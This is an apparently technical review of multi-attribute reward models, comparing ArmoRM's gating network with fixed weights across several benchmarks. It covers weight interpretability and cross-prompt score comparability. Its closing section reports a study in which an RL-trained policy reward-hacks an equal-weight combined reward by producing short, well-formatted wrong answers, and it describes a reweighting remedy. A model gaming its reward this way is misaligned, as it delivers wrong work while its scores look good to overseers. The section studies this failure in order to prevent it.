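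A gate that takes only the prompt as input gives the same weights to two people who type the same words but want different answers. MiCRo addresses this in a second stage of training, which adds context such as the user's instructions or history to the gate's input. For each new preference pair, it multiplies the weight of head k by exp(−Lₖ/τ), where Lₖ is that head's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair and τ controls the size of the step. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and trains the gate to reproduce them. When τ is 1, the new weights equal the shares qₖ from MoE-DPO. The heads stay fixed during this stage, so the gate can adapt to a new kind of user from a few pairs.

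## How accurately fixed and gated weights rank responses

A gating network can reproduce any fixed weights of the same kind, so it can fit its training pairs at least as well as they can. It won't necessarily rank new pairs better, because a flexible rule can also learn quirks of its training data. Wang and colleagues added the most direct test to their ArmoRM paper after the first preprint, in the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024.

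### ArmoRM with and without its gate

The team compared two versions of the reward model on RewardBench. Both used the same 19 attribute heads and verbosity correction, and only the weights differed. In one version, the gating network set the weights for each prompt. In the other, the team fitted a single set of weights in the same training setup and used it for every prompt.

*RewardBench* (2024) sorts pairs of responses into five categories, and guessing picks the better response about 50% of the time. The Chat category contains fairly easy comparisons from ordinary conversation. Chat Hard contains closer comparisons, including trick pairs in which the worse response reads well but answers a slightly different question. Safety covers requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. The Reasoning category contains correct mathematics and code paired with faulty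 versions. Prior Sets, which comes from older preference datasets, counts half as much as each other category.

The table also includes the original Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone.

| Category | Original Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gating network | Gate minus fixed | Points added to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
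| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 | +14.5 | +3.2 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 | +4.8 | +1.1 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 | +4.1 | +4.1 |

The category weights add up to 4.5, so a one-point gain in a category with a weight of 1 adds 0.22 points to the overall score. Chat Hard therefore accounted for about 3.2 points of the 4.1-point overall gain. The other four categories together added less than one point because losses on Chat and Prior Sets cancelled much of the gain on Reasoning.

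The gate raised accuracy on Safety by only 2.0 points, although Wang and colleagues had cited prompts that invite unsafe answers as a reason to vary the weights. The fixed weights already ranked 90.2% of the Safety pairs correctly, which left less room for improvement. That only partly explains the small gain, because the gate also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors on Safety (20%) than on Chat Hard (38%) or Reasoning (64%). The shortage of safety pairs in the gate's training data may have limited its improvement.

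On Chat, the gate made about five times as many errors as the fixed weights, 3.1% against 0.6%. Other reward models show a similar trade-off. HelpSteer2's 340B model scores 87.1 on Chat Hard and 95.8 on Chat, while the original Bradley-Terry model scores 65.1 on Chat Hard and 99.4 on Chat. A plausible reason is that the more polished response is usually better in Chat, whereas Chat Hard includes pairs chosen so that the more polished response is worse. A reward model whose scores depend less on polish would then do better on Chat Hard and slightly worse on Chat.

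### What the attribute scores contributed

ArmoRM scores 5.4 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model it started from. The gate accounts for 4.1 of those points. The other 1.3 come from replacing the single score with 19 attribute scores, the verbosity correction and fixed weights.

Switching to attribute scores with fixed weights raised Reasoning by 6.1 points and Safety by 2.4, more than the gate then added in either category. But the switch lowered Chat Hard by 2.8 points, so all of ArmoRM's improvement on Chat Hard came from the gate.

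Wang and colleagues concluded that setting the weights by prompt is particularly effective in complex and nuanced cases. The results fit that conclusion, but they could also have a simpler explanation. Fixed weights are a compromise between ten very different training datasets and may suit ordinary chat badly. A gate can learn which weights suit each broad kind of prompt without picking up finer differences in what users want.

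A developer could test this by fitting one set of fixed weights for each kind of task and using a simple classifier to choose between them. If five sets of weights recovered most of the 4.1 points, the gate's ability to adjust to individual prompts would matter little. A developer could also fit the fixed weights to chat comparisons alone and measure how much the Chat Hard score rises. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment. They also don't specify whether the fixed weights could be negative, though a negative weight proved useful in a search over HelpSteer2's weights. The 84.9 score came from one fitting procedure, and better fixed weights for these 19 heads may exist.

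Fixed weights can do well on Chat Hard when the attribute scores are good. HelpSteer2's 70B model scores 80.3 with fixed weights, compared with 76.8 for ArmoRM, which uses a gate. Training data seems to explain much of this difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that earlier Llama 3 70B reward models trained on Anthropic's data or the original HelpSteer did not exceed 60% on Chat Hard, while the same base model trained on HelpSteer2 exceeded 80%. ArmoRM's heads were trained on the original HelpSteer and other older datasets, so its gate may have been compensating for weak attribute scores. If so, a gate would add less to a reward model with better attribute scores.

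### Could the gain be an accident?

The choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the gain on Chat Hard. The set contains 456 pairs, so a gain of 14.5 points means the gate ranked 66 more pairs correctly. Even if the two versions disagreed on as many pairs as their scores allow, the standard error of that difference would be about 17 pairs. The smaller changes on Safety and Prior Sets are less certain.

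Training also adds random variation, because a network trained twice from different random starting values gives slightly different results. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but CSPF, which also trains a small network on top of frozen reward models, offers a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues ran each version of CSPF three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.7 points in overall accuracy. ArmoRM's gate may vary more or less than that, but 4.1 points would be a surprisingly large difference to arise from random variation in training.

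A bias in the benchmark is harder to rule out. HelpSteer2-Preference reports that three of Chat Hard's six subsets use human labels and the other three use labels from GPT-4. Its best reward model scored within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the strongest outside model at the time, on the human-labelled subsets, but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the GPT-4-labelled ones. Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4, so it may have learned GPT-4's preferences as well as general quality.

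The same could be true of ArmoRM, because its gate was trained partly on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. The fixed weights were trained on the same data, but 19 weights can't match a particular judge's preferences nearly as closely as a network with millions of parameters can. Wang and colleagues report only the total for Chat Hard, not the subset results that would show whether the gate also improved agreement with people.

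Reasoning raises a similar concern. The mathematics solutions in the gate's training data came from a collection called PRM-Phase-2, and the name of RewardBench's mathematics subset, math-prm, suggests a related source. Wang and colleagues don't report checking for overlap, and even without repeated problems, the gate could have learned which attributes separate good solutions from bad ones in that collection. Discarding the entire gain on Reasoning would still leave an overall advantage of 3.0 points.

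The experiment is therefore good evidence that this gate ranked RewardBench pairs better than these fixed weights. It used one 8B backbone and one benchmark, and Wang and colleagues list both as limitations.

### Comparing ArmoRM with other reward models

HelpSteer2's reward models also predict attributes but use fixed weights, so they can serve as a second test only if every model is scored by the same rule. Wang and colleagues' overall scores include Prior Sets, while many later results omit that category because of flaws in its data. Omitting it widens the gap between ArmoRM and HelpSteer2's 340B model from 0.3 to 1.2 points. The table below averages the other four categories for every model.

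| Reward model | Base model | How it produces one score | RewardBench, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bradley-Terry model | Llama 3 8B | Single output | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM, fixed weights | Llama 3 8B | Fitted weights | 86.1 |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | Gating network | 90.8 |
| QRM | Llama 3 8B | Gating network | 91.2 |
| HelpSteer2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Weights tuned by search | 88.8 |
| HelpSteer2 340B | Nemotron-4 340B | Weights tuned by search | 92.0 |
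| HelpSteer2-Preference, five attributes | Llama 3.1 70B | Weights tuned by search | 92.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, helpfulness ratings | Llama 3.1 70B | Single output | 93.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, preference pairs | Llama 3.1 70B | Single output | 92.7 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, ratings then pairs | Llama 3.1 70B | Single output | 94.1 |

ArmoRM, which uses gating, scores 2.0 points higher than HelpSteer2's fixed-weight 70B model and 1.2 points lower than its fixed-weight 340B model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the gate, because the models also differ in size, training data and how much of the network the developers trained.

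ArmoRM leads the 70B HelpSteer2 model by 6.6 points on Reasoning and 5.6 on Chat, but trails it by 3.5 on Chat Hard and 0.6 on Safety. ArmoRM's gate was trained on many pairs about code and mathematics, whereas HelpSteer2 leaves out prompts containing code, so ArmoRM's lead on Reasoning could easily come from that difference in data. The HelpSteer2 models also had the advantage of weights tuned on RewardBench itself.

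QRM, which predicts a distribution of scores for each attribute, is much closer to ArmoRM in design. Dorka reports that it scores 0.4 points higher than ArmoRM on average, with gains of 0.3 on Chat, 1.7 on Chat Hard and 0.7 on Reasoning, and a loss of 1.1 on Safety. He suspects that predicting distributions helps the model handle conflicting annotations.

A difference of 0.4 is not enough evidence for that explanation. Dorka trained the gate for three passes through the data, used a lower learning rate than ArmoRM's, and capped the number of ratings for each attribute. Any of these changes could move the score by a few tenths of a point. His table also overstates the gain over the original Bradley-Terry model. It includes Prior Sets in that model's score (83.6) but not in QRM's (91.2), which makes the gap 7.6 points. When Prior Sets is excluded for both models, leaving the same four categories,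 the gap is 6.5 points.

QRM doesn't provide a second test of gating either. Dorka notes that developers could combine QRM's distributions with fixed weights, but he doesn't report a version that does so.

### Ratings, preferences and a single score

The HelpSteer2-Preference results raise the question of whether a reward model needs several attribute scores to rank responses well. Before HelpSteer2-Preference compared ratings with preferences, studies had used different prompts and responses for each, so researchers couldn't separate the effect of annotation type from the effect of data quality. Converting ratings into preference pairs didn't solve this problem, because Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs were relatively weak in the paper's early experiments.

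They therefore had annotators do both tasks. Three to five people rated each of two responses, then stated which they preferred and how strongly. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. The team averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They dropped pairs where even those three disagreed widely or the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

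The best rating-based model, trained to predict only helpfulness, scored 93.0, while the best model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. The team concluded that the format of the annotations matters little as long as training uses all the information in them, including, for preferences, how strongly annotators preferred one response.

Training on both helpfulness ratings and preferences worked better than training on either alone. The team first trained a model on the ratings and then continued training it on the preferences, which raised the score to 93.7. They reached 94.1 with ExPO, a technique that extends the change in the model's parameters from the second stage, in this case to 1.52 times its original size. The team chose that factor by trying values in steps of 0.1 and then 0.01. Such a fine search can easily fit chance features of the data used to choose the factor, so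 the last 0.4 points deserve less confidence than the gain from combining the data.

All three of these models output a single score and beat the five-attribute model with tuned weights. They also beat ArmoRM and QRM, but with a base model almost nine times as large. None of these teams trained a gate on HelpSteer2's attribute scores, so the results don't show what a gate would add to a larger model with better ratings. Still, these models are evidence that a reward model can reach the top of RewardBench without any rule for combining attributes.

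### Standings on harder benchmarks

By the end of 2024, a lead of a few tenths of a point near the top of RewardBench was weak evidence of a better reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF training. The paper also introduced a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with 18,593 prompts to RewardBench's 2,985.

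In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found signs that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark. Scores on the old and new versions agreed more closely for reward models the researchers trained themselves than for models from other developers.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and focus, and tests whether a reward model treats equally valid answers alike. For example, if a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct, so neither should get a much higher reward. The focus category uses the same kind of misleading responses as Chat Hard. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the rejected responses instead discuss its environmental effects or later changes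 in public opinion.

In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25% on average. Scores averaged about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, partly because of this format. If a model ranked each pair correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would rank the correct response above all three others 73% of the time.

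Malik and colleagues' results from June 2025 allow two comparisons between attribute-based and single-score models with the same base:

| Reward model | Base model | Type | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | Attribute-based | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | Single score | 75.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Attribute-based | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Single score | 73.1 |
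| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Single score | 84.1 |

The attribute-based models lead by 0.9 and 0.8 points. These gaps are small, and differences in training data could explain them. QRM-Gemma's lead comes mainly from factual accuracy, where it scores 78.5 to Skywork's 73.7. It scores lower on precise instructions, 37.2 to 40.3. The comparison includes no fixed-weight version of QRM-Gemma or URM, so the results don't measure the effect of gating. ArmoRM is not among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, the lowest of which scored 72.5.

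The newer Skywork model leads the list at 84.1, 11 points above its predecessor. Both produce a single score and use Llama 3.1 8B. The main change Zhang and colleagues mention is a larger effort to collect and select preference data. If that is the cause, the gain from better data is more than ten times the gap between attribute-based and single-score models in the table.

Ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts the results of best-of-n selection well, but it predicts PPO results less well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and performance on seven other tests when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. With PPO, nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on standard tests.

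The most recent comparison that includes ArmoRM is Zhang and colleagues' work on CSPF, from July 2026. They measured agreement with human votes on comparisons from LM-Arena and on the human-preference part of PPE:

| Method | LM-Arena (%) | PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 54.59 | 55.08 |
| OffsetBias | 48.62 | 55.79 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 60.43 | 60.24 |
| Average of the three models' scores | 56.49 | 58.93 |
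| Log-sigmoid sum of the three | 56.58 | 59.54 |
| Skywork-V2-8B with an extra trained head | 66.84 | 61.17 |
| CSPF | 68.04 | 61.67 |

ArmoRM trails Skywork-V2-8B by more than 5 points on both tests. Skywork's model is about a year newer, so the gap mostly reflects progress in training reward models. OffsetBias is a fairer comparison, since it also dates from 2024 and uses an 8B Llama 3 model. ArmoRM beats it by 6.0 points on LM-Arena and loses by 0.7 on PPE, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the test.

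The averages show how much fixed weights can reduce accuracy when the scores differ in quality. Equal weights give ArmoRM and OffsetBias two-thirds of the total weight, although each is less accurate alone than Skywork. Weights fitted to preference data could have favoured Skywork, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test such weights or a gate that mixes the three scores.

CSPF combines the models' hidden states instead. For each reward model, it separates information shared by all three from information specific to that model, and a trained network turns all of it into one reward. Each model's influence can therefore vary with both the prompt and the response. When Zhang and colleagues measured these influences, Skywork usually had the most, but OffsetBias or ArmoRM had more for some responses.

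CSPF beats the log-sigmoid sum by 11.5 points on LM-Arena, but most of that gap has little to do with combining models. CSPF was trained on other LM-Arena votes, while the log-sigmoid sum used those votes only to set the scale and reference point of each score. Skywork with an extra head trained on the same votes is a better baseline. Its backbone stayed frozen and it used no other reward model, yet it gained 6.4 points on LM-Arena over the original Skywork. Adding the other two models through CSPF brought a further 1.2 points on LM-Arena and 0.5 on PPE.

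The ArmoRM experiment lacked a control for the gate's extra trainable capacity. One such control would be a small network, trained on the same million preference pairs, that takes the backbone's hidden state for the prompt and response and outputs a reward directly, without attribute scores. Comparing it with ArmoRM would show how much of the gate's 4.1-point gain came from extra capacity and how much from choosing weights for named attributes.

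Adding more scores doesn't reliably improve the ranking. Zhang and colleagues added four more reward models to CSPF one at a time, starting with specialists in mathematics and code. Every larger combination did worse than the original three models on both LM-Arena and PPE.

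## What the weights reveal and whether scores compare across prompts

Wang and colleagues wanted ArmoRM to be accurate, but they also wanted people to be able to see why a response scored well and correct the weighting if the reason was a bad one. In their example, 40% of a score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. Anyone who saw that split would notice the bias towards long answers and could reset the model to score on helpfulness alone.

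### The weights for a list of synonyms

The code that Wang and colleagues published to demonstrate ArmoRM uses a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". The response lists nine words, with "stunning" in it twice. The code prints the three largest coefficients, after the verbosity correction:

| Attribute | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

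The prompt has nothing to do with code, yet code complexity gets about a fifth of the gate's total weight, two and a half times as much as instruction-following. The printout omits the other 16 attributes, which share up to 0.72 of the weight, with no more than 0.079 each. The paper's diagram is much easier to read, but it is only an illustration. It gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8, correctness 0.6 and verbosity −0.2, and a softmax can't produce both 0.8 and 0.6 because its weights must add up to 1.

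Taken literally, the output means ArmoRM scores a list of synonyms largely on its complexity as code. That would be a strange reason to prefer a response, but ArmoRM may still rank such lists well.

### Why odd weights can still rank well

HelpSteer2's ratings for helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated (0.943) that shifting weight between them changes few rankings. Take two responses that differ in the usual way, with one better on both attributes:

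| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Reward with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Response B | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.62 | 2.78 |
| A's lead | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Both models score A higher, by nearly the same margin, even though their weights suggest that the first mainly rewards helpfulness and the second correctness. Their rankings differ only on unusual pairs. If A were 0.3 more helpful but 0.2 less correct, it would lead by 0.25 under the first weights and trail by 0.15 under the second.

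If score differences follow a bell curve and two scores have correlation ρ, the share of pairs they rank differently is roughly arccos(ρ)/π. The two weighted sums above have a correlation of 0.96, so they would disagree on about 9% of pairs. Moving all the weight from helpfulness to correctness would reverse the ranking of about 11% of pairs. Moving it to coherence, which has a correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness, would reverse 33%. Moving it to verbosity, which has a correlation of 0.06 with helpfulness, would reverse 48%, close to the 50% expected if the scores were uncorrelated.

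Correlation also makes a gate's weights partly arbitrary. If two heads always gave the same score difference, the Bradley-Terry loss would depend only on their combined weight, and the split between them would depend on the gate's random starting values and the course of training. A second gate could therefore give most of code complexity's weight to a different head and rank responses just as well. There is some evidence of overlap in ArmoRM. *reward-lens* reports cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.95 between the directions for four broad qualities in ArmoRM's hidden state, where 1 would mean identical directions. A developer could train several gates from different starting values and trust only the weights that are similar across all of them.

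Zhang and colleagues, who trained a preference head and attribute heads on one backbone, also rely on attributes tending to improve along with overall preference. Under this assumption, they prove that a higher preference score raises the guaranteed minimum for the average attribute score.

Another response to correlated attributes is to drop most of them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open family of models, reports correlations among ratings of helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. A large Qwen model rated responses from a pool of 30 models to 60,829 prompts. After the team removed the effects of the prompt and of the responding model, helpfulness still correlated with the other three attributes at 0.64 to 0.75. The team decided to score responses on helpfulness alone during one stage of training.

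Those correlations are much lower than 0.943. By the formula above, switching from helpfulness to another aspect would reverse 23% to 28% of rankings, although some of those reversals would come from noise in the ratings. Truthfulness correlated least with the other aspects, so a developer should worry most about losing it.

None of this proves that correlation explains the weight on the code-complexity head. The head may duplicate others, or it may detect something useful in ordinary text that its name doesn't describe.

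### Whether a head measures what its name says

The demonstration allows a check of five heads against human ratings on one response, the synonym list. The human ratings were 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The first two predictions are within 0.2 of the human ratings, and the others are 0.5 to 0.7 lower. The response has no human rating for code complexity, so the head that had the most weight can't be checked.

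Even accurate predictions over thousands of responses wouldn't show that a correctness head measures correctness. A head that reproduced the helpfulness ratings perfectly would have a correlation of 0.943 with the correctness ratings, so it would look like an excellent correctness head. A proper test needs responses that rate high on one quality and low on the other, such as a clear, well-organised answer with a wrong date.

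In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) create such responses by having a language model rewrite a response to change one attribute. They then measure how the reward changes. But the rewriter also changes other things. In one test, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. FsfairX, the reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone, scored one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

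The solution was to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference. The method works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward independently of the attribute being tested.

On real reward models, simply comparing responses with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues tested complete reward models, but the same procedure would also suit individual attribute heads. For example, adding a factual error to an answer should lower its correctness score without changing its complexity score. Changing each attribute in turn and recording the effect on every head would show which heads are accurately named.

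*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) reverses the order, labeling heads only after testing them. It extracts unnamed heads from preference data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and then tests the top 100 on groups of comparisons that each concern a known attribute. Different heads did best on different attributes. The best head's accuracy is an optimistic estimate, because choosing the highest of 100 scores on a test favors heads that were lucky on it. Still, each label is based on a measurement, unlike ArmoRM's label "code complexity" when that head scores ordinary text.

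### Whether a weight shows influence

A weight can be misleading even when the head scores its attribute accurately because, as with fixed weights, an attribute's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between responses to the same prompt. If every list of synonyms gets nearly the same code-complexity score, the weight of 0.199 adds nearly the same amount to each list's reward, and the other attributes determine the ranking.

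The split into 40% helpfulness and 60% length has a similar problem, because it describes only one response's score. If coherence has a weight of 0.3 and two responses both score 0.9 for it, coherence adds 0.27 to each total. That may be half of each total, but it doesn't affect the difference between them. A better explanation compares two responses and lists each attribute's weight multiplied by the difference in its scores. These products add up to the difference between the totals.

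Even an exact breakdown of the reward doesn't establish what caused it. The reward-lens experiments split the reward into contributions from 64 components inside the network, then swapped each component's activity between the better and worse response to measure its actual effect. In ArmoRM, the size of a component's contribution had almost no rank correlation with the size of its effect (−0.03 on average). This is a reason for caution about such explanations, but the test used only three pairs of responses and examined the network's layers rather than its attribute heads, so it doesn't directly test ArmoRM's weights.

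A list of weights also can't show a preference without its own attribute. In very small probes, with two pairs each, ArmoRM gave higher rewards to confident wording and to formatted text, but none of its 19 attributes is named for confidence or formatting. If these preferences are real, they must come from the scores for other attributes.

### Whether changing a weight fixes the problem

Without the verbosity correction, the proposed fix for length bias, which moves all the weight from length to helpfulness, would be incomplete because any preference for length in the helpfulness score would remain.

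Corrections can also have side effects. NCSOFT designed its OffsetBias reward model to remove several biases from FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to Reber and colleagues, the length bias fell less than it appeared to in simple comparisons, and the changes may have accidentally penalised complexity.

A gating network has no single weight that a developer can change. A developer who thinks code complexity is irrelevant to a prompt asking for synonyms could set its weight to zero for every prompt and rescale the rest, but that would also remove it from coding prompts. Setting it to zero only for prompts without code would require a rule for recognising them. If the developer retrained the gate without the code-complexity head, weight might move to overlapping heads and produce much the same rankings. To check this, the developer would have to rank held-out pairs before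 and after the change, including pairs on which code complexity conflicts with the other attributes.

### What prompt-dependent weights do to the scale

Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, but filtering a training set compares responses to different prompts. For example, a developer might keep the top 30% of all responses, or everything above a threshold. Wang and colleagues argued in the HelpSteer2 paper that regression scores can be compared across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, which can shift from prompt to prompt.

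Fixed positive weights preserve a basic form of comparability. If one response scores higher than another on every attribute, it gets the higher reward, whatever the two prompts are. Prompt-dependent weights don't guarantee this. In the following example, the average score over many responses is 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for coherence:

| | Helpfulness | Coherence | Weights | Reward | Reward after subtracting the averages |
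|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C to prompt 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.66 | −0.08 |
| Response D to prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.12 |

D is worse than C on both attributes but gets the higher reward, because prompt 2 puts most of the weight on coherence, and coherence scores are usually high. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep D and discard C.

To separate this effect, let μᵢ be the average score for attribute i. The reward is then

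R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) μᵢ + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) (rᵢ(x, y) − μᵢ)

The first sum depends on the prompt but not on the response. ArmoRM's gate was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two responses to the same prompt, so the sum cancels and nothing in the training kept it constant across prompts. The regression heads learned scores with a fixed level, but the gate lets the level of the combined reward shift between prompts.

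Subtracting the first sum removes this shift without changing the ranking of responses to any one prompt. In the example, it puts C ahead. The rewards still aren't fully comparable, because losing 0.1 on helpfulness lowers the reward by 0.08 on prompt 1 and only 0.02 on prompt 2. This difference is reasonable if the reward should reflect what matters for each prompt, but it is a problem if the developer wants one standard of quality for the whole dataset.

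### Measurements from Poolwise

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the share of a score's variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. A share of 0 means all prompts have the same average score, and a share near 1 means the score depends almost entirely on the prompt.

| Score | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer2 | Between-prompt share, HelpSteer |
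|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness head | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ArmoRM, combined reward | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On HelpSteer2, about four-fifths of the variation in ArmoRM's combined reward comes from differences between prompts, while almost none of the variation in the human ratings does. A single threshold on that reward would therefore select responses mainly by which prompt they answer. (An estimate of the between-prompt share can fall slightly below zero when the true share is close to zero.)

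Another result suggests that the gate causes much of the increase from 0.51 to 0.81. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the combined reward and the helpfulness head had the same share, 0.59. With only one instruction, the gate gives every response the same weights. The test doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because replacing the prompt also changes the attribute scores. A version of ArmoRM with fixed weights on all 19 heads would have made a better comparison.

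A large between-prompt share isn't necessarily harmful. On HelpSteer, the 30% of responses that ArmoRM's helpfulness head scored highest had an average human rating of 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from 12 separate responses, the average rating of the selected responses fell to 3.20, so some of the variation between prompts reflected real differences in the quality of their answers. These tests used the helpfulness head, not the combined reward, so how much harm the gate's shifts do, if any, is unknown.

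Poolwise also supports the HelpSteer2 team's argument about training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, using either regression or the Bradley-Terry loss. Both ranked responses to the same prompt about equally well (68.1% accuracy for regression and 66.8% for Bradley-Terry). But the highest-scoring 30% of responses across prompts had an average rating of 3.22 under regression and 3.04 under Bradley-Terry. When the researchers kept the rating gap within each pair but replaced the pair's average rating with another pair's, the regression result fell to 3.14. At least part of regression's advantage therefore came from learning the right level for each prompt.

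Bradley-Terry scores can still be useful for filtering, even though they can shift from prompt to prompt. Responses selected using three released Bradley-Terry models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.27, compared with 3.28 to 3.33 for three attribute-based models using their helpfulness heads. Two of the attribute-based models had been trained on HelpSteer ratings, which may explain part of the small difference.

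Even so, thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. For five of those six models, a threshold set to keep 30% of responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. The average human helpfulness ratings of the two datasets differ by only 0.08. A developer who filters by score should therefore reset the threshold for each new dataset and check it against human ratings of a sample.

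## What happens when a policy is trained on the combined reward

A ranking test scores the reward model on pairs of responses from other sources. In training, the policy writes the responses, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Responses that the reward model overrates therefore make up a growing share of what it scores, even if they were rare at first.

A flaw that is rare in the starting model can dominate the ideal policy. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses to a prompt exploits a weakness in the combined reward, and its reward is 10β higher than the others', where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of an exploit by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so exploits make up 96% of its responses. A benchmark built from ordinary responses would almost never contain these exploits.

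The combination rule can create a weakness in the combined reward even when every score is accurate. People usually attribute these weaknesses to a fault in one of the scores, such as a preference for long answers.

### A collapse under equal weights

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem and added up three scores with equal weights:

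- Correctness is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
- Format is 1 if the response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and otherwise 0.
- Length is 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, format and length combined, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. This gain of 0.696 more than offset the loss of 0.168 on correctness.

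The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Such an answer scores 0 for correctness, 1 for formatting and 1 for length, for a total of 2. A correct answer of acceptable length with a formatting mistake also totals 2, so the training algorithm treats them the same.

The token limit probably explains why the policy moved towards wrong answers. The tie alone doesn't, since a short, well-formatted correct answer would earn 3. In an invented example, a careful attempt at a hard problem finishes within 2,800 tokens half the time and is then right 80% of the time. An attempt that runs out of tokens earns nothing, so the careful attempt's average reward is 0.5 × (0.8 + 1 + 1) = 1.4. A quick guess that is right 5% of the time but always neat and short averages 2.05. Correctness would need a weight above 2.9 for careful attempts to earn more than guesses on average, or above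 10 if careful attempts finished only a quarter of the time.

Recovery gets harder as guessing becomes more common. If every problem were equally difficult, a policy that is right 25.8% of the time would get all eight answers wrong in 9% of groups, and one that is right 9.0% of the time would do so in 47% of groups. When all eight answers are wrong, only format and length can affect the update.

### A remedy that raises the weight of the lagging score

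Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training. For each score i, it keeps running estimates of the mean μᵢ, the standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the mean, Δᵢ. Three factors then set the weight:

Sᵢ = softplus(5 × (μ̄ − μᵢ)), Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ / μᵢ, Pᵢ = softplus(−5 × Δᵢ)

wᵢ = K · SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ

Here μ̄ is the average of the K means, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth curve close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The full formula adds a tiny constant to μᵢ to avoid dividing by zero. A score gains weight if its mean is below the others, if it varies a lot relative to its mean, or if it has stopped improving.

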